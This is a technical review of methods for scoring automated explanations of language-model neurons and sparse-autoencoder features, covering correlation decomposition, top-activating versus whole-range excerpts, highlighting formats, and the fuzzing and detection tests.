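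The between-excerpt term cannot exceed $\eta$. Predictions that are constant within each excerpt score $r_b\,\eta$, which reaches its maximum of $\eta$ when they equal the true means. Predictions with the same mean on every excerpt score at most $\sqrt{1-\eta^2}$, however well they order the tokens. Chen also shows that a scorer can change its result without changing its judgement of individual tokens, by adding a constant to all its predictions for certain excerpts. As the constants grow, the result approaches the score of the constants alone.

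The size of $\eta$ depends on how the feature fires. Suppose half the test excerpts are top-activating and the other half silent, and that the feature fires with equal strength on a share $p$ of the tokens in each top-activating excerpt. Then $\eta = \sqrt{p/(2-p)}$. For excerpts of 64 tokens this gives:

| Active tokens in each top-activating excerpt | Best score from excerpt means alone | Best score with the same mean on every excerpt |
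|---|---|---|
| 1 of 64 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 6 of 64 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| 16 of 64 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| 32 of 64 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 64 of 64 | 1.00 | 0 |

When a feature fires on one token per excerpt, as the stop feature usually would, the correlation score gives almost no credit for recognising the excerpt, whereas for a feature that is on throughout certain passages, it gives credit only for recognising the excerpt.

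### Features that are always somewhat active

The table is for a feature that is inactive on random text. But some neurons, and many other directions in a model's internal state, have values that rise and fall across all tokens. For these, choosing the top excerpts creates differences that ordinary text mostly lacks.

Suppose the excerpts' mean activations follow a bell curve and account for a tenth of the variance in ordinary text, and variation inside excerpts accounts for the rest. On random excerpts, $\eta$ is about 0.32. The 20 highest excerpts out of 50,000 lie on average about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. In a test where half the excerpts are these top excerpts, the variance between excerpts is almost four times as large as on random excerpts, and $\eta$ rises to about 0.54. Among the top excerpts alone, whose means are close together, $\eta$ is about 0.08.

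A scorer that can judge only the general level of each excerpt could therefore get up to 0.08 on top-activating excerpts, 0.32 on random ones and 0.54 on the mixture. A sparse feature whose label scores 0.4 on each kind of excerpt, and about the same on the mixture, would score higher than this on each kind separately but lower than 0.54 on the mixture.

Reweighting would remove this distortion and return the estimate to the 0.32 of ordinary text. It is also practical, because the activations are known before any predictions are made. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, the first version of their crowd study, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that sampling images in proportion to the square of the neuron's activation, and then reweighting, was much more efficient than uniform sampling, though less efficient than their method that also uses a guess about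 the concept. But even with reweighting, a pooled correlation does not test whether an explanation predicts which tokens within an excerpt activate the feature. If a feature is inactive on nearly all text and fires on half the tokens of the few excerpts where it is active, predicting only each excerpt's mean activation can score 0.71 on ordinary text, compared with 0.58 on an even mixture, because recognising the rare active excerpts is most of the task in ordinary text.

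### The Pythia-70M result of 2023

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) published some of the first evidence that SAE features are easier to explain than neurons. In earlier experiments on Pythia-70M, a small open model, the same group had found a result that seemed to contradict itself.

The group followed OpenAI's protocol, with GPT-3.5 as the scorer. It ranked excerpts from 50,000 web texts by the feature's average activation, and GPT-4 wrote an explanation from five of the top 20. The group took only one excerpt from each text, because several from the same text could produce strong but spurious correlations. It computed separate correlations for the top excerpts, the random excerpts and all ten together, for 40 to 150 features per method.

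The baselines for the SAE features were the model's own coordinates (the individual numbers in its internal state), random directions, and directions from two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. In one of the model's MLP layers, which contain its neurons, the SAE features scored higher than all the baselines on the mixture.

The results were different in the residual stream, the running state that each layer reads and adds to. There the average mixture score of the SAE features was no higher than that of the single coordinates. The coordinates also scored better than random directions, which was odd because researchers have little reason to expect single coordinates to mean anything in particular. But when the group scored the top and random excerpts separately, the SAE features beat every baseline on both.

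The coordinates scored well on the mixture because of differences between excerpts. Some stayed high throughout an excerpt, for example in text that was mostly numbers. An explanation such as "numeric values, sequences, and lists" was enough for GPT-3.5 to predict high activity throughout those excerpts and low activity elsewhere. Within a single excerpt, the predictions had little or no correlation with the true activations. In Chen's formula, these coordinates had a high $\eta$ and a high $r_b$, with $r_w$ near zero. Ranking the excerpts by average activation probably strengthened the effect, since ranking by peak activation would also have included excerpts with a single strong token.

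### Keeping only random excerpts with some activity

Another detail of the protocol put the SAE features at a disadvantage. To avoid undefined correlations, the group kept only random excerpts on which the feature's activation varied. This rule excludes nothing for a coordinate of the residual stream, which varies on every excerpt, but an SAE feature is inactive on most text, so the rule leaves only excerpts on which it fires.

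The comparison is therefore harder for the SAE feature. Random excerpts on which it fires tend to resemble the top-activating ones in subject matter, so the scorer has less information to distinguish them, and the difference in mean activation is also smaller. In the extreme case, a feature that fires equally on six tokens of every excerpt has an $\eta$ of zero, and telling the two kinds of excerpt apart does not raise the score. For a coordinate that varies everywhere, the random excerpts are still arbitrary text.

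The group tried to measure this in the MLP layer. A learned offset, almost always negative, silences SAE features by pushing weak values below zero, where the SAE sets them to zero. Without the offset, the features became essentially useless for predicting variation in random excerpts, though they still beat the baselines on the mixture. Adding a similar offset to neurons and random directions may have slightly raised their random-only scores, but did not noticeably raise their mixture scores. The group suggested that an offset has two opposing effects. It removes noise, which makes a feature easier to predict within excerpts, but it also makes the surviving random excerpts more like the top ones. This interpretation was tentative, and the experiment did not separate the two effects.

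The rule also changes what a random-only score means. If the feature fires in every random excerpt, the score measures how well the explanation covers typical activity, but not whether it wrongly predicts activity in text where the feature is silent. The protocol leaves out the rarest features, because it skips any feature that varies on fewer than 20 of the 50,000 excerpts. A feature that fires in 1 excerpt in 10,000 would appear in about five of them and be skipped.

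Cunningham and colleagues report in the paper that the contradiction in the residual stream did not last. Using 150 features per method, they found that SAE features beat the baselines on the mixture there as well. Their advantage was large in early layers, about equal to that of independent component analysis in layer 4, and minimal in the last layer. The researchers no longer found the single coordinates any more interpretable than random directions. They also reported random-only scores to check that the mixture had not made the task too easy. These scores were much lower for every method, but SAE features still consistently led, most clearly in the early layers.

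The earlier result is thus poor evidence that SAEs fail in the residual stream. It is still a good example of how one method can score worse than another on the mixture but better on both of its parts. The group would have missed this if it had computed only the usual score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, similarly count plain correlation among the reliable metrics and correlation on top-and-random samples among those that fail their checks.

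### How much of GPT-4's score the excerpts could supply

OpenAI's 2023 release lets researchers measure the mixture's effect on the scores that started the field. For each neuron, it contains the explanation, the scoring excerpts, the true activations and GPT-4's prediction for every token. Chen sampled 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons and recomputed GPT-4's scores from the stored predictions. The recomputed scores matched the published ones to within rounding error, so the reanalysis uses the same pooling as OpenAI.

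Chen then compared GPT-4 with predictors not designed to find the right tokens, and with two newer models given the same explanations.

| Predictor | Information it uses | Mean score on 400 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The true mean activation of each excerpt | 0.288 |
| First-five rule | The excerpt's place in the file | 0.227 |
| Jev, a 2026 commercial model | The explanation and the text | 0.197 |
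| GPT-4, 2023 | The explanation and the text | 0.160 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, an open model | The explanation and the text | 0.125 |
| Jev with shuffled explanations | Another neuron's explanation and the text | 0.017 |

The oracle's score is the average $\eta$ of these test sets. A neuron that fired equally on ten of the 64 tokens in each top excerpt and on nothing else would give about the same score. The file lists each neuron's five top-activating excerpts before the random ones, so the first-five rule predicts 1 on every token of the first five excerpts and 0 on every other token. It uses neither the explanation nor the text, yet it beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons.

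This does not show that GPT-4 took a shortcut. The oracle uses the true activations, which no real scorer has, so it gives an upper limit for predictions based on excerpt means alone. Chen found the first-five rule after looking at the data, and a rule chosen that way tends to look better than it is. GPT-4 never saw the order of the excerpts, so it could not have applied the rule. If it gained from differences between excerpts, it did so by reading the text and judging that the explanation fitted some excerpts better than others, which is a legitimate use of an explanation.

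Most of GPT-4's score probably came from within the excerpts. On average, $r_w$ was 0.143, $r_b$ was 0.270 and $\hat{\eta}$ was 0.296. Putting these averages into the formula gives about 0.13 for the within-excerpt term and 0.02 for the between-excerpt term. This split is rough, because the average of a product differs from the product of the averages, but the gap between the two terms is wide.

The mixture makes the total score ambiguous. A score of 0.160 might mean modest skill at finding tokens, or a fair ability to spot the right excerpts but no skill at finding tokens. The pooled score cannot distinguish these cases, because on this benchmark a predictor with no token-level information can score higher than GPT-4 did.

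The data also have a small known flaw. OpenAI reported in August 2023 that it had run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different version of the function that produces a neuron's output, according to a copy of the release notes on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. In GPT-2 small, the median activation error was 0.009, and one value in a thousand was off by more than 0.17. This should matter little for the comparison, since Chen graded every predictor against the same stored values.

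### A newer scorer's lead

Jev is a model that returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Chen asked it to rate each token on a ten-level scale. Jev scored 0.037 higher than GPT-4 on average and did better on 256 of the 400 neurons. Chen had chosen this comparison in advance, after a pilot on 40 neurons, and Jev still scored higher when the pilot neurons were excluded.

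About 0.010 of the lead came from within excerpts and 0.027 from between them, so nearly three quarters of it reflected better separation of active excerpts from inactive ones. Jev's average predictions varied more from excerpt to excerpt than GPT-4's did ($\hat{\eta}$ of 0.393) and followed the true means more closely ($r_b$ of 0.322). Chen split the score this way after seeing the results, so the split is weaker evidence than the overall lead.

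Jev was still somewhat better at finding tokens, with an $r_w$ of 0.165 against GPT-4's 0.143. But the lead disappeared when Chen replaced the ordinary correlation with a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values. GPT-4 averaged 0.083 and Jev 0.074, a difference that could be chance. So the result depends partly on how far apart the predictions are, not only on their order. For example, if the true activations are 0, 1 and 2 and the predictions are 0, 1 and 4, the rank correlation is 1 but the ordinary correlation is 0.96.

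Jev predicted each activation from the whole excerpt, while GPT-4 used only the text up to that token. This advantage seems to explain little, since Jev's average fell only from 0.185 to 0.182 when Chen restricted it in the same way on 100 neurons. Jev may also have been trained on OpenAI's data, which had been public since 2023. That possibility is harder to rule out because Jev's makers do not disclose its training data.

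The balance was different on a set of 49 SAE features from GPT-2 small. Chen built this set from fresh text, using five activating and five random excerpts per feature, and placed the activations at random positions so that a token's position gave no clue to the peak. Jev averaged 0.331, of which 0.285 came from within excerpts and 0.045 from between them. The oracle that used excerpt means scored only 0.166, as expected for features that fire on a few tokens at a time.

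Chen recommends publishing the within-excerpt part beside every simulation score. This requires no more model calls, because $r_w$ comes from the same predictions as the pooled score. Publishing it would have exposed the Pythia coordinates at once. A shuffled-explanation control would probably have missed them, because a label about numbers helps a scorer recognise text full of numbers and another feature's label usually does not.

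## Comparisons of the strongest activations with the whole range

A test set of top-activating and random excerpts mostly leaves out a sparse feature's weak and moderate activations, which make up most of its activity. An explanation that fits only the strongest excerpts can therefore score well under any scoring method. Researchers have looked for what these sets leave out by taking top excerpts from different corpora and by sampling further down the activation range.

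### One neuron with three apparent meanings

Top-activating examples misled human readers before researchers used language models to write explanations. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT, a 2018 language model. The corpora were Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, other Wikipedia text, and online novels. The researchers summarised each sentence as 768 numbers from BERT's last layer and treated each number as the activation of one neuron. Then they read the ten sentences from each corpus that activated a given neuron most strongly.

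Neuron 221 looked easy to label from any one corpus, but its top-activating sentences suggested a different label in each. In Quora, they were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and opened with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was top-activating or random. Both annotators found a shared pattern in 20 of the 25 top-activating sets for neurons (80%) and in 4 of the 29 random sets (14%). But the average neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora, and random mixtures of neurons showed a pattern about as often as single neurons did, in 27 of 33 sets (82%). A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own.

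Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's internal space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction come from a different region for each corpus. Neighbouring sentences in that space also tend to share a subject, so ten extreme sentences can look alike even if the direction has nothing to do with that subject. The annotators also contributed to the effect, because some saw patterns much more readily than others. The 1% of Quora sentences that lay farthest from the rest supplied 48% of all the top-ten examples, but the effect persisted when the researchers left them out.

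The same study also examined the whole range of activations. It sorted each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words appeared in each group. In 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, depending on the corpus, the word became steadily more or less frequent from the lowest group to the highest, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. The trend held in all four corpora for 1.9% of the pairs, which would almost never happen by chance. Some neurons therefore carry a meaning that holds across corpora, but it appears as a gradual trend, which the researchers expect to be hard to spot in the top ten sentences.

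Current pipelines use much broader corpora, which should help. Paulo and colleagues found that switching to a corpus closer to their SAE's training text raised the median detection score only from 0.74 to 0.76. But the switch also cut the share of features that fired fewer than 200 times from 30% to 15%, so the corpus still strongly affects which excerpts are available for rare features.

### Eleven intervals from zero to the maximum

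Anthropic's interpretability team had judged neurons mostly by their top examples in earlier work, but noticed that many neurons that seem to have a single meaning at their strongest activations have several at weaker ones. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues on the team therefore divided each feature's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 intervals of equal width and drew examples from all of them.

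Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated the examples without knowing whether they came from an SAE feature or a neuron. A rating could reach 14 points: up to 3 for his confidence in an interpretation, 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the feature's effect on the model's next word fitted it, and 3 for how specific the interpretation was. He rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median feature interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it.

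The interpretations fitted higher activation intervals better than lower ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have learned a direction slightly off from the correct one. For example, a direction 20 degrees off would still respond to the intended concept at 94% of full strength, but it could respond to an unrelated concept at up to 34%. The strongest activations would then all come from the intended concept, and the weaker ones from a mixture of concepts.

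Weak activations can also fit a label better than they first appear to. One feature in the same SAE responds to DNA sequences, and all ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA. At lower activations, an automatic check for strings of A, T, C and G often found no match. When the researchers read a sample of the disagreements between the feature and the check, all but two were DNA, often with spaces or punctuation that the check did not allow.

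### A scoring set from the whole range

Rating by hand was too slow for thousands of features, so Bricken and colleagues also had Claude write explanations and predict activations from them. The two tasks used different excerpts from the same kinds of text, each nine tokens long.

| Kind of excerpt | Used to write the explanation | Used to score it |
|---|---|---|
| From the highest activation interval | 10 | 6 |
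| From 12 other intervals, two each | 24 | 24 |
| Random | 5 | 10 |
| With a top-activating token in other contexts | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 49 | 60 |

Claude predicted a whole number from 0 to 9 for each of the 540 tokens in the scoring set. The score was the rank correlation between the predictions and the true activations, or zero if all the predictions were the same. SAE features again scored much higher than neurons.

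This set is harder than most because 20 of its excerpts contain a top-activating token in other contexts. For the stop feature, these excerpts would contain "stop" in sentences such as "The bus will stop here". The broad label would lead the scorer to predict activity there, so the set can expose the error, which random excerpts almost never do.

Bricken and colleagues did not follow OpenAI's protocol because, for a sparse feature, a top-and-random test mainly measures whether the scorer can tell large activations from zero. The objection is fair, although the scorer must also find the right words within each top-activating excerpt.

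The team also tried weighting the tokens by their true frequency, but for such rare features almost all of the weight fell on the ten random excerpts. Many features' scores dropped close to zero, and the team worried that the weighting would favour overly narrow explanations. They used unweighted scores for their main results.

A test that samples from the whole range can still be easy for some features. As a control, the team shuffled the model's weights, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. In the automated test, these features had a higher median score than those from the real model. Many of them fired on a single token wherever it appeared, which makes a label easy to write and apply. Among features that responded to more than one token, those from the real model scored higher.

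### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature in their largest SAE whose strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also activated more weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rated how well about 1,000 of the feature's activations fitted the label, from 0 (the feature is irrelevant to the passage) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the activating text). *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity* (Burget, 2024) reproduces the scale. The strong activations all fitted well, and the fit worsened as the activation fell. Anthropic calls this measure the feature's specificity, but in the terms used for testing labels it is closer to recall, because it measures how much of the feature's activity the label covers.

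In the blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, AIZI (2024) argued that the feature label "Golden Gate Bridge" gave a false sense of security. By Anthropic's ratings, the median activation was irrelevant to the bridge. Reading the published graph by eye, AIZI estimated that the label fitted fewer than 10% of the activations. Burget likewise thought that features were trustworthy only above an activation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 on the published plots, and noted that few activations were that strong.

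AIZI also objected to showing examples from evenly spaced intervals instead of deciles, the ten groups with equal numbers of activations. Suppose a feature's activations follow an exponential distribution, with many weak values and few strong ones, and its maximum is ten times its average. If the range is divided into 11 intervals of equal width, the lowest holds 60% of the activations and the five highest together hold less than 0.5%. Showing the same number of examples from each interval therefore greatly overrepresents rare, strong activations. With deciles, nine of the ten groups lie below 23% of the maximum. AIZI suggested that Anthropic print each interval's share of the activations beside its examples, which would let readers correct for the imbalance.

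Templeton and colleagues had already given reasons not to worry much about weak activations. They expected very weak ones to carry little meaning, and found that setting them to zero could make features more specific without substantially increasing the SAE's error. They also argued that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour.

One of AIZI's former co-authors made a similar point in reply to the post. Removing small activations changes the model's predictions less than removing large ones, so a fair measure would weight each activation by its size. The share of the feature that the label explains would then be the sum of the bridge-related activations divided by the sum of all the feature's activations.

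If the label fits only the strongest tenth of the hypothetical feature's activations, the share of the feature's activity it covers depends on the measure. The label covers 10% by count, 33% when activations are weighted by their size, and 60% when they are weighted by their squares, which is how they count towards the SAE's reconstruction error.

The same co-author thought that weak activations could cause problems. A later part of the model might add a weak bridge signal to a weak signal for positive sentiment, and a researcher who understood only the strong activations could not interpret the result. AIZI proposed treating features as inactive below about half of their maximum. That would discard more than 99% of the hypothetical feature's activations.

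How serious the problem is depends on how the feature is used. Templeton and colleagues steered the model by fixing the bridge feature at ten times its maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. For steering, the meaning of the strongest activations matters most. AIZI's counterexample was a "code error" feature used as an alarm to shut down an AI system. Weak activations on other text would set off false alarms, and a higher threshold would miss some real errors. A label used for monitoring therefore needs testing at every activation strength that can trigger an alarm.

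Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported a similar difficulty to the one with Anthropic's SAEs. A large fraction of their features' random activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a clear single meaning.

Top examples also don't show text that fits the label but fails to activate the feature. Templeton and colleagues found such failures hard to measure rigorously, though the bridge feature did fire on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) measures them by checking whether a feature stays active when text is paraphrased. It warns that a feature may look coherent on its top examples but fail to activate on paraphrases of them.

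### Labels from three kinds of excerpt

The Golden Gate dispute was about one label, but EleutherAI tested the effect of top excerpts on many labels, starting with GPT-2 in 2024. It gave the explainer excerpts drawn from the very top of the activation range, the 200 strongest, all activating excerpts, or a mixture. Labels based on the top excerpts were narrow and scored worse across the whole range than labels based on all activating excerpts.

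Paulo and colleagues repeated the comparison on more than 500 features of a larger model, Gemma 2 9B. They gave the explainer activating excerpts taken from the top of the range, at random from the whole range, or in equal numbers from each part of it. They tested every label the same way, on 100 activating excerpts (ten from each decile) and 100 non-activating ones. The table gives the median scores.

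| Excerpts for the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Random label, for comparison | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Paulo and colleagues call the improvement over top excerpts significant, but median fuzzing and detection scores differ by only 0.02 to 0.04. Scores vary much more between features, with the middle half of the detection scores for labels based on top excerpts ranging from 0.62 to 0.82.

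The advantage of the wider sample depends partly on the test, because labels written from the top excerpts do better on the embedding score. A small model converts the label and each excerpt into lists of numbers, and the score is the chance that an activating excerpt is closer to the label than a non-activating one. Labels from the top excerpts may do better because they are short and concrete, which makes them more similar to matching text.

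The medians don't show that the two kinds of label led to different mistakes. With top-based labels, the scorer accepted fewer non-activating excerpts (higher specificity) but missed more of the activating ones (lower sensitivity). The sensitivity of these labels fell steeply towards the weakest deciles. Labels from the wider samples also lost accuracy there, but the loss was smaller.

Some of this advantage comes from the design of the comparison. EleutherAI itself remarked that scores should rise when the excerpts used to write explanations match those used to test them. A critic who considers weak activations noise could say that labels written from the top excerpts lose points for ignoring noise. Two of Paulo and colleagues' examples show that whether this is fair depends on the feature.

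### The "buffer" and "food" features

For one feature, the top excerpts led to a label about buffers that separate or protect things in physical, chemical or digital settings. Excerpts from the whole range led to a wider label that also covered zones and cushions, the words "buff" and "buffs", and the television character Buffy.

| Feature | Excerpts for the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
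| Buffer | Top-activating | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Buffer | Whole range | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food | Top-activating | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Random activating | 0.57 | 0.54 |

A single sentence described the buffer feature's weaker activations well enough to score 0.93 in detection, so they were not noise. The top-based label missed many of them. It scored 0.74, which means it identified only 48 of the 100 activating excerpts if it made no false alarms on the 100 non-activating ones.

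The "food" feature shows the opposite problem. The explainer described passages about food, including leftovers and the pleasure of eating, when it was given the top excerpts. Given random activating excerpts, it wrote a vague label about words that come before or after prepositions and articles, and that label did little better than guessing.

The food label also fit most of the weaker excerpts. Its detection score of 0.89 means that it matched at least 78 of the 100 activating excerpts, which came from all ten deciles. But the explainer did not find this pattern when given a varied sample. Whole-range excerpts give the explainer more complete evidence, but they can make the pattern harder to find.

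Neither kind of excerpt is therefore always better for writing labels, so it would be sensible to write one label from each and keep the one that scores higher on the whole range. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing a million labels with their setup costs 200 dollars. Scoring them by detection with an open model costs about 5,900 dollars, so most of the cost of a second label comes from testing it.

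### Why a test on top excerpts hides the loss

The choice is simpler for the test. Suppose that a label picks out a share $R_j$ of the activating excerpts in decile $j$, where decile 10 is the strongest. Its recall over the whole range is the average:

$$R = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} R_j$$

A test on top-activating excerpts covers only the upper end of decile 10. Suppose a label picks out every excerpt in the three strongest deciles and a quarter of the excerpts in the other seven. Its recall across all ten deciles is 0.475, and if it makes no false alarms its balanced accuracy is 0.74, the same as the narrow buffer label's detection score. On top-activating and random silent excerpts, it would score 1. Adding more random silent excerpts would not reveal the missed activations, because they can only reveal false alarms.

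Writing the label from top excerpts makes this failure more likely, because neither the explainer nor the scorer sees examples of the feature's weaker activity. Using different excerpts for writing and testing does not solve the problem if both sets come from the top. Paulo and colleagues point out that the difference between their labels would have disappeared if they had used only the strongest excerpts for scoring. The buffer label that missed about half of the feature's activity would have looked as good as the one that covered nearly all of it.

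## How tokens are highlighted, and what highlighting tests

An excerpt does not show the explainer which tokens activated the feature, so researchers add the activations to the text. They use several formats, which differ in length and in how easily a model can read them. In fuzzing, the scorer instead has to judge whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activated the feature.

### One sentence in five formats

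Paulo and colleagues' explainer prompt includes a demonstration with a feature that fires on idioms. In the fragment "and he was over the moon to find", the feature's activations are 5 on "over", 6 on "the" and 9 on "moon". The table shows the fragment in five formats.

| Format | What the explainer reads |
|---|---|
| Token list | `and 0`, `he 0`, `was 0`, `over 5`, `the 6`, `moon 9`, `to 0`, `find 0`, with each pair on its own line |
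| Marks around active tokens | `and he was <<over the moon>> to find` |
| Marks around tokens above 70% of the excerpt's maximum | `and he was over the <<moon>> to find` |
| Marks, then strengths | `and he was <<over the moon>> to find`, then `over 5, the 6, moon 9` |
| Plain text, then strengths | `and he was over the moon to find`, then `over 5, the 6, moon 9` |

In 2023, OpenAI used the token list and rescaled activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* uses the same format with later explainer models such as GPT-4o.

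EleutherAI replaced the list with marks in 2024. Neighbouring active tokens share one pair of marks, so the explainer receives "over the moon" as a phrase. EleutherAI also added an option to mark only tokens whose activation is above some share of the excerpt's maximum, which helps with features that are active on many tokens at once. It used the 70% cut-off in the table to label the features behind one classifier.

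Delphi, the software that EleutherAI released for this pipeline, uses a cut-off of 30% of the excerpt's peak activation, so whether it marks a token depends on the rest of the excerpt. It marks a token with an activation of 2 if the peak is 5, but not if the peak is 9. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) follows Delphi's format, except that it marks every token above a fixed activation level.

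Paulo and colleagues add the activation strengths after each marked excerpt. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), which labels directions in a small add-on to a trained model, gives its explainer plain text followed by the active tokens and their strengths. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* shows 24 tokens around the peak and names the peak token. It also lists the ten next tokens that the feature promotes most, which describe the feature's effect rather than the text that activates it.

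### What the format does to the label

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, calculated that the token list takes about four times as many tokens as the text itself, and argued that the interleaved numbers make the text hard to follow. They compared it with four shorter formats on neurons of GPT-2 XL, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as explainers. The shorter formats show only the most active tenth of tokens.

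The table gives the average simulation score on randomly chosen neurons. It also gives the average rating, from 1 to 5, that five of the paper's authors gave without knowing which format had produced each label.

| Format | Tokens per prompt | Score, GPT-3.5 | Score, GPT-4 | Rating, GPT-3.5 | Rating, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token list | 2,338 | 0.096 | 0.121 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
| Text, then active tokens | 959 | 0.125 | 0.124 | 4.31 | 4.40 |
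| Text with active tokens in brackets | 886 | 0.113 | 0.124 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| Brackets, then active tokens | 1,032 | 0.124 | 0.119 | 4.20 | 4.35 |
| Brackets, then active tokens with strengths | 1,360 | 0.109 | 0.122 | 3.84 | 4.31 |

With GPT-3.5, all four shorter formats beat the list on both measures. With GPT-4, the differences were not statistically significant. The companion page to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* gives an example of GPT-3.5's difficulty with the list. From the token list, GPT-3.5 labelled one neuron as responding to words about financial markets, and raters gave that label 1.4. When it saw the text followed by the active tokens, it labelled the neuron as responding to the preposition "to", and raters gave that label 4.8.

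On neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's release, the token list scored slightly higher than the best alternative when GPT-4 was the explainer, at 0.228 against 0.225. Lee and colleagues discount this result because OpenAI had obtained the original scores with GPT-4 and the token list, so choosing neurons by those scores favoured that format.

Later comparisons also found that a capable explainer needs little beyond the marks. EleutherAI found in 2024 that adding activation strengths did not significantly improve scores on GPT-2 or Llama 3 8B. Paulo and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B. The median fuzzing score was 0.76 with strengths and 0.75 without, and the median detection score was 0.74 with strengths and 0.73 without. The middle half of the features ranged from about 0.65 to 0.86 in fuzzing, so a difference of 0.01 is negligible. The choice of format for writing labels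 now depends mostly on cost.

### Fuzzing step by step

In Paulo and colleagues' version of fuzzing, the scorer judges five shuffled items at a time, as in detection. According to the instructions, all, some or none of the five may be correct. An item is correct only if every marked token fits the label.

The warning matters because the mix of correct and incorrect items varies between groups. If a test shuffles 100 correct and 100 incorrect items together and splits them into groups of five, about 6% of the groups will contain only one kind. A scorer that assumed every group was mixed would get at least one answer wrong in each of those groups.

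The prompt also contains solved examples. One of them uses the label "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position".

| Marked tokens | Subject of the excerpt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "tight end" | A Patriots player | 1 |
| "about", "men" | Offensive line coaches | 0 |
| "defensive", "to the" | A college player at a media day | 0 |
| "running backs", "end" | Football players | 1 |
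| "line", "tackle", "tackle", "guard" | Offensive linemen | 1 |

The third item counts as wrong because "to the" does not fit the label, although "defensive" arguably does. The last two count as correct although none of the marked positions is a tight end, so the scorer learns from the example to apply the label generously. The solved example for detection uses the same label but rejects a passage about a defensive end. Scorers may therefore learn different standards for the two tests from a handful of cases.

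Because every marked token must fit, features that fire on many separate tokens may score lower than others with equally good labels. If a scorer judges each marked token separately and wrongly rejects a fitting one 5% of the time, it accepts 90% of correct items with two marks but only 63% of those with nine. Merging neighbouring tokens reduces the problem, since a scorer can judge "over the moon" as one phrase.

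Fuzzing does not test whether a label also fits unmarked tokens. For example, in "Don't stop at the stop sign", the hypothetical stop feature fires only on the first "stop", so only that token is marked. A scorer with the label "the word 'stop'" correctly answers 1, even though the label also fits the second "stop". In simulation, the same scorer would predict activity on both, and its correlation on this excerpt would be 0.63 instead of 1.

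### Wrong tokens in the right text, or random tokens in other text

A fuzzing test needs both correctly and incorrectly highlighted excerpts, and researchers have made the incorrect ones in two ways. EleutherAI's July 2024 version used only text on which the feature fires. It took seven excerpts from each decile of the activation range and highlighted five of them correctly. In the other two, it highlighted randomly chosen inactive tokens, matching the average number of active tokens per excerpt. This gave 50 correct and 20 incorrect items per feature.

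EleutherAI wrote that fuzzing "utterly fails" to classify the incorrect items, and suggested that the task might be too hard. It found this concerning because randomly chosen tokens ought to be easy to reject. A scorer that recognised the passage but ignored the marks would fail in the same way, accepting all 70 items and getting a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

The version that came into wider use takes its incorrect items from text that does not activate the feature. According to Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz*, which describes how the site runs the test, the pipeline highlights random tokens in this text, matching the proportion highlighted in the activating excerpts. It uses 100 items of each kind.

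The two designs detect different faults in a label. Suppose the stop feature has the label "encouragement to keep going", which describes many of the right passages but not the right token. If an incorrect item is "Don't stop **now**", the scorer may accept it because "now" is part of the encouragement, and this mistake lowers the score, as it should. If the incorrect item is instead a passage about tax law with "the" marked, the scorer rejects it from the subject alone. It can then get both correct and incorrect items right without deciding which token matters.

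Text that doesn't activate the feature exposes a label so vague that it fits words everywhere, such as "common English words". Activating text with the wrong tokens highlighted exposes such labels too. Non-activating text can also reveal that a label describes the wrong subject matter. Testing only on activating text cannot do that reliably, because the feature responds to every passage in such a test.

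Neither detection nor fuzzing is good at exposing the flaw in the explanation "the word 'stop'". With 100 silent excerpts, detection has about a 9% chance of including a stray "stop". In fuzzing, the random mark must also land on that word, which lowers the chance to about 0.3% with one mark in each 32-token excerpt. With two marks, the chance of exposing the flaw is close to zero, because the scorer should reject the item if the other marked token does not fit.

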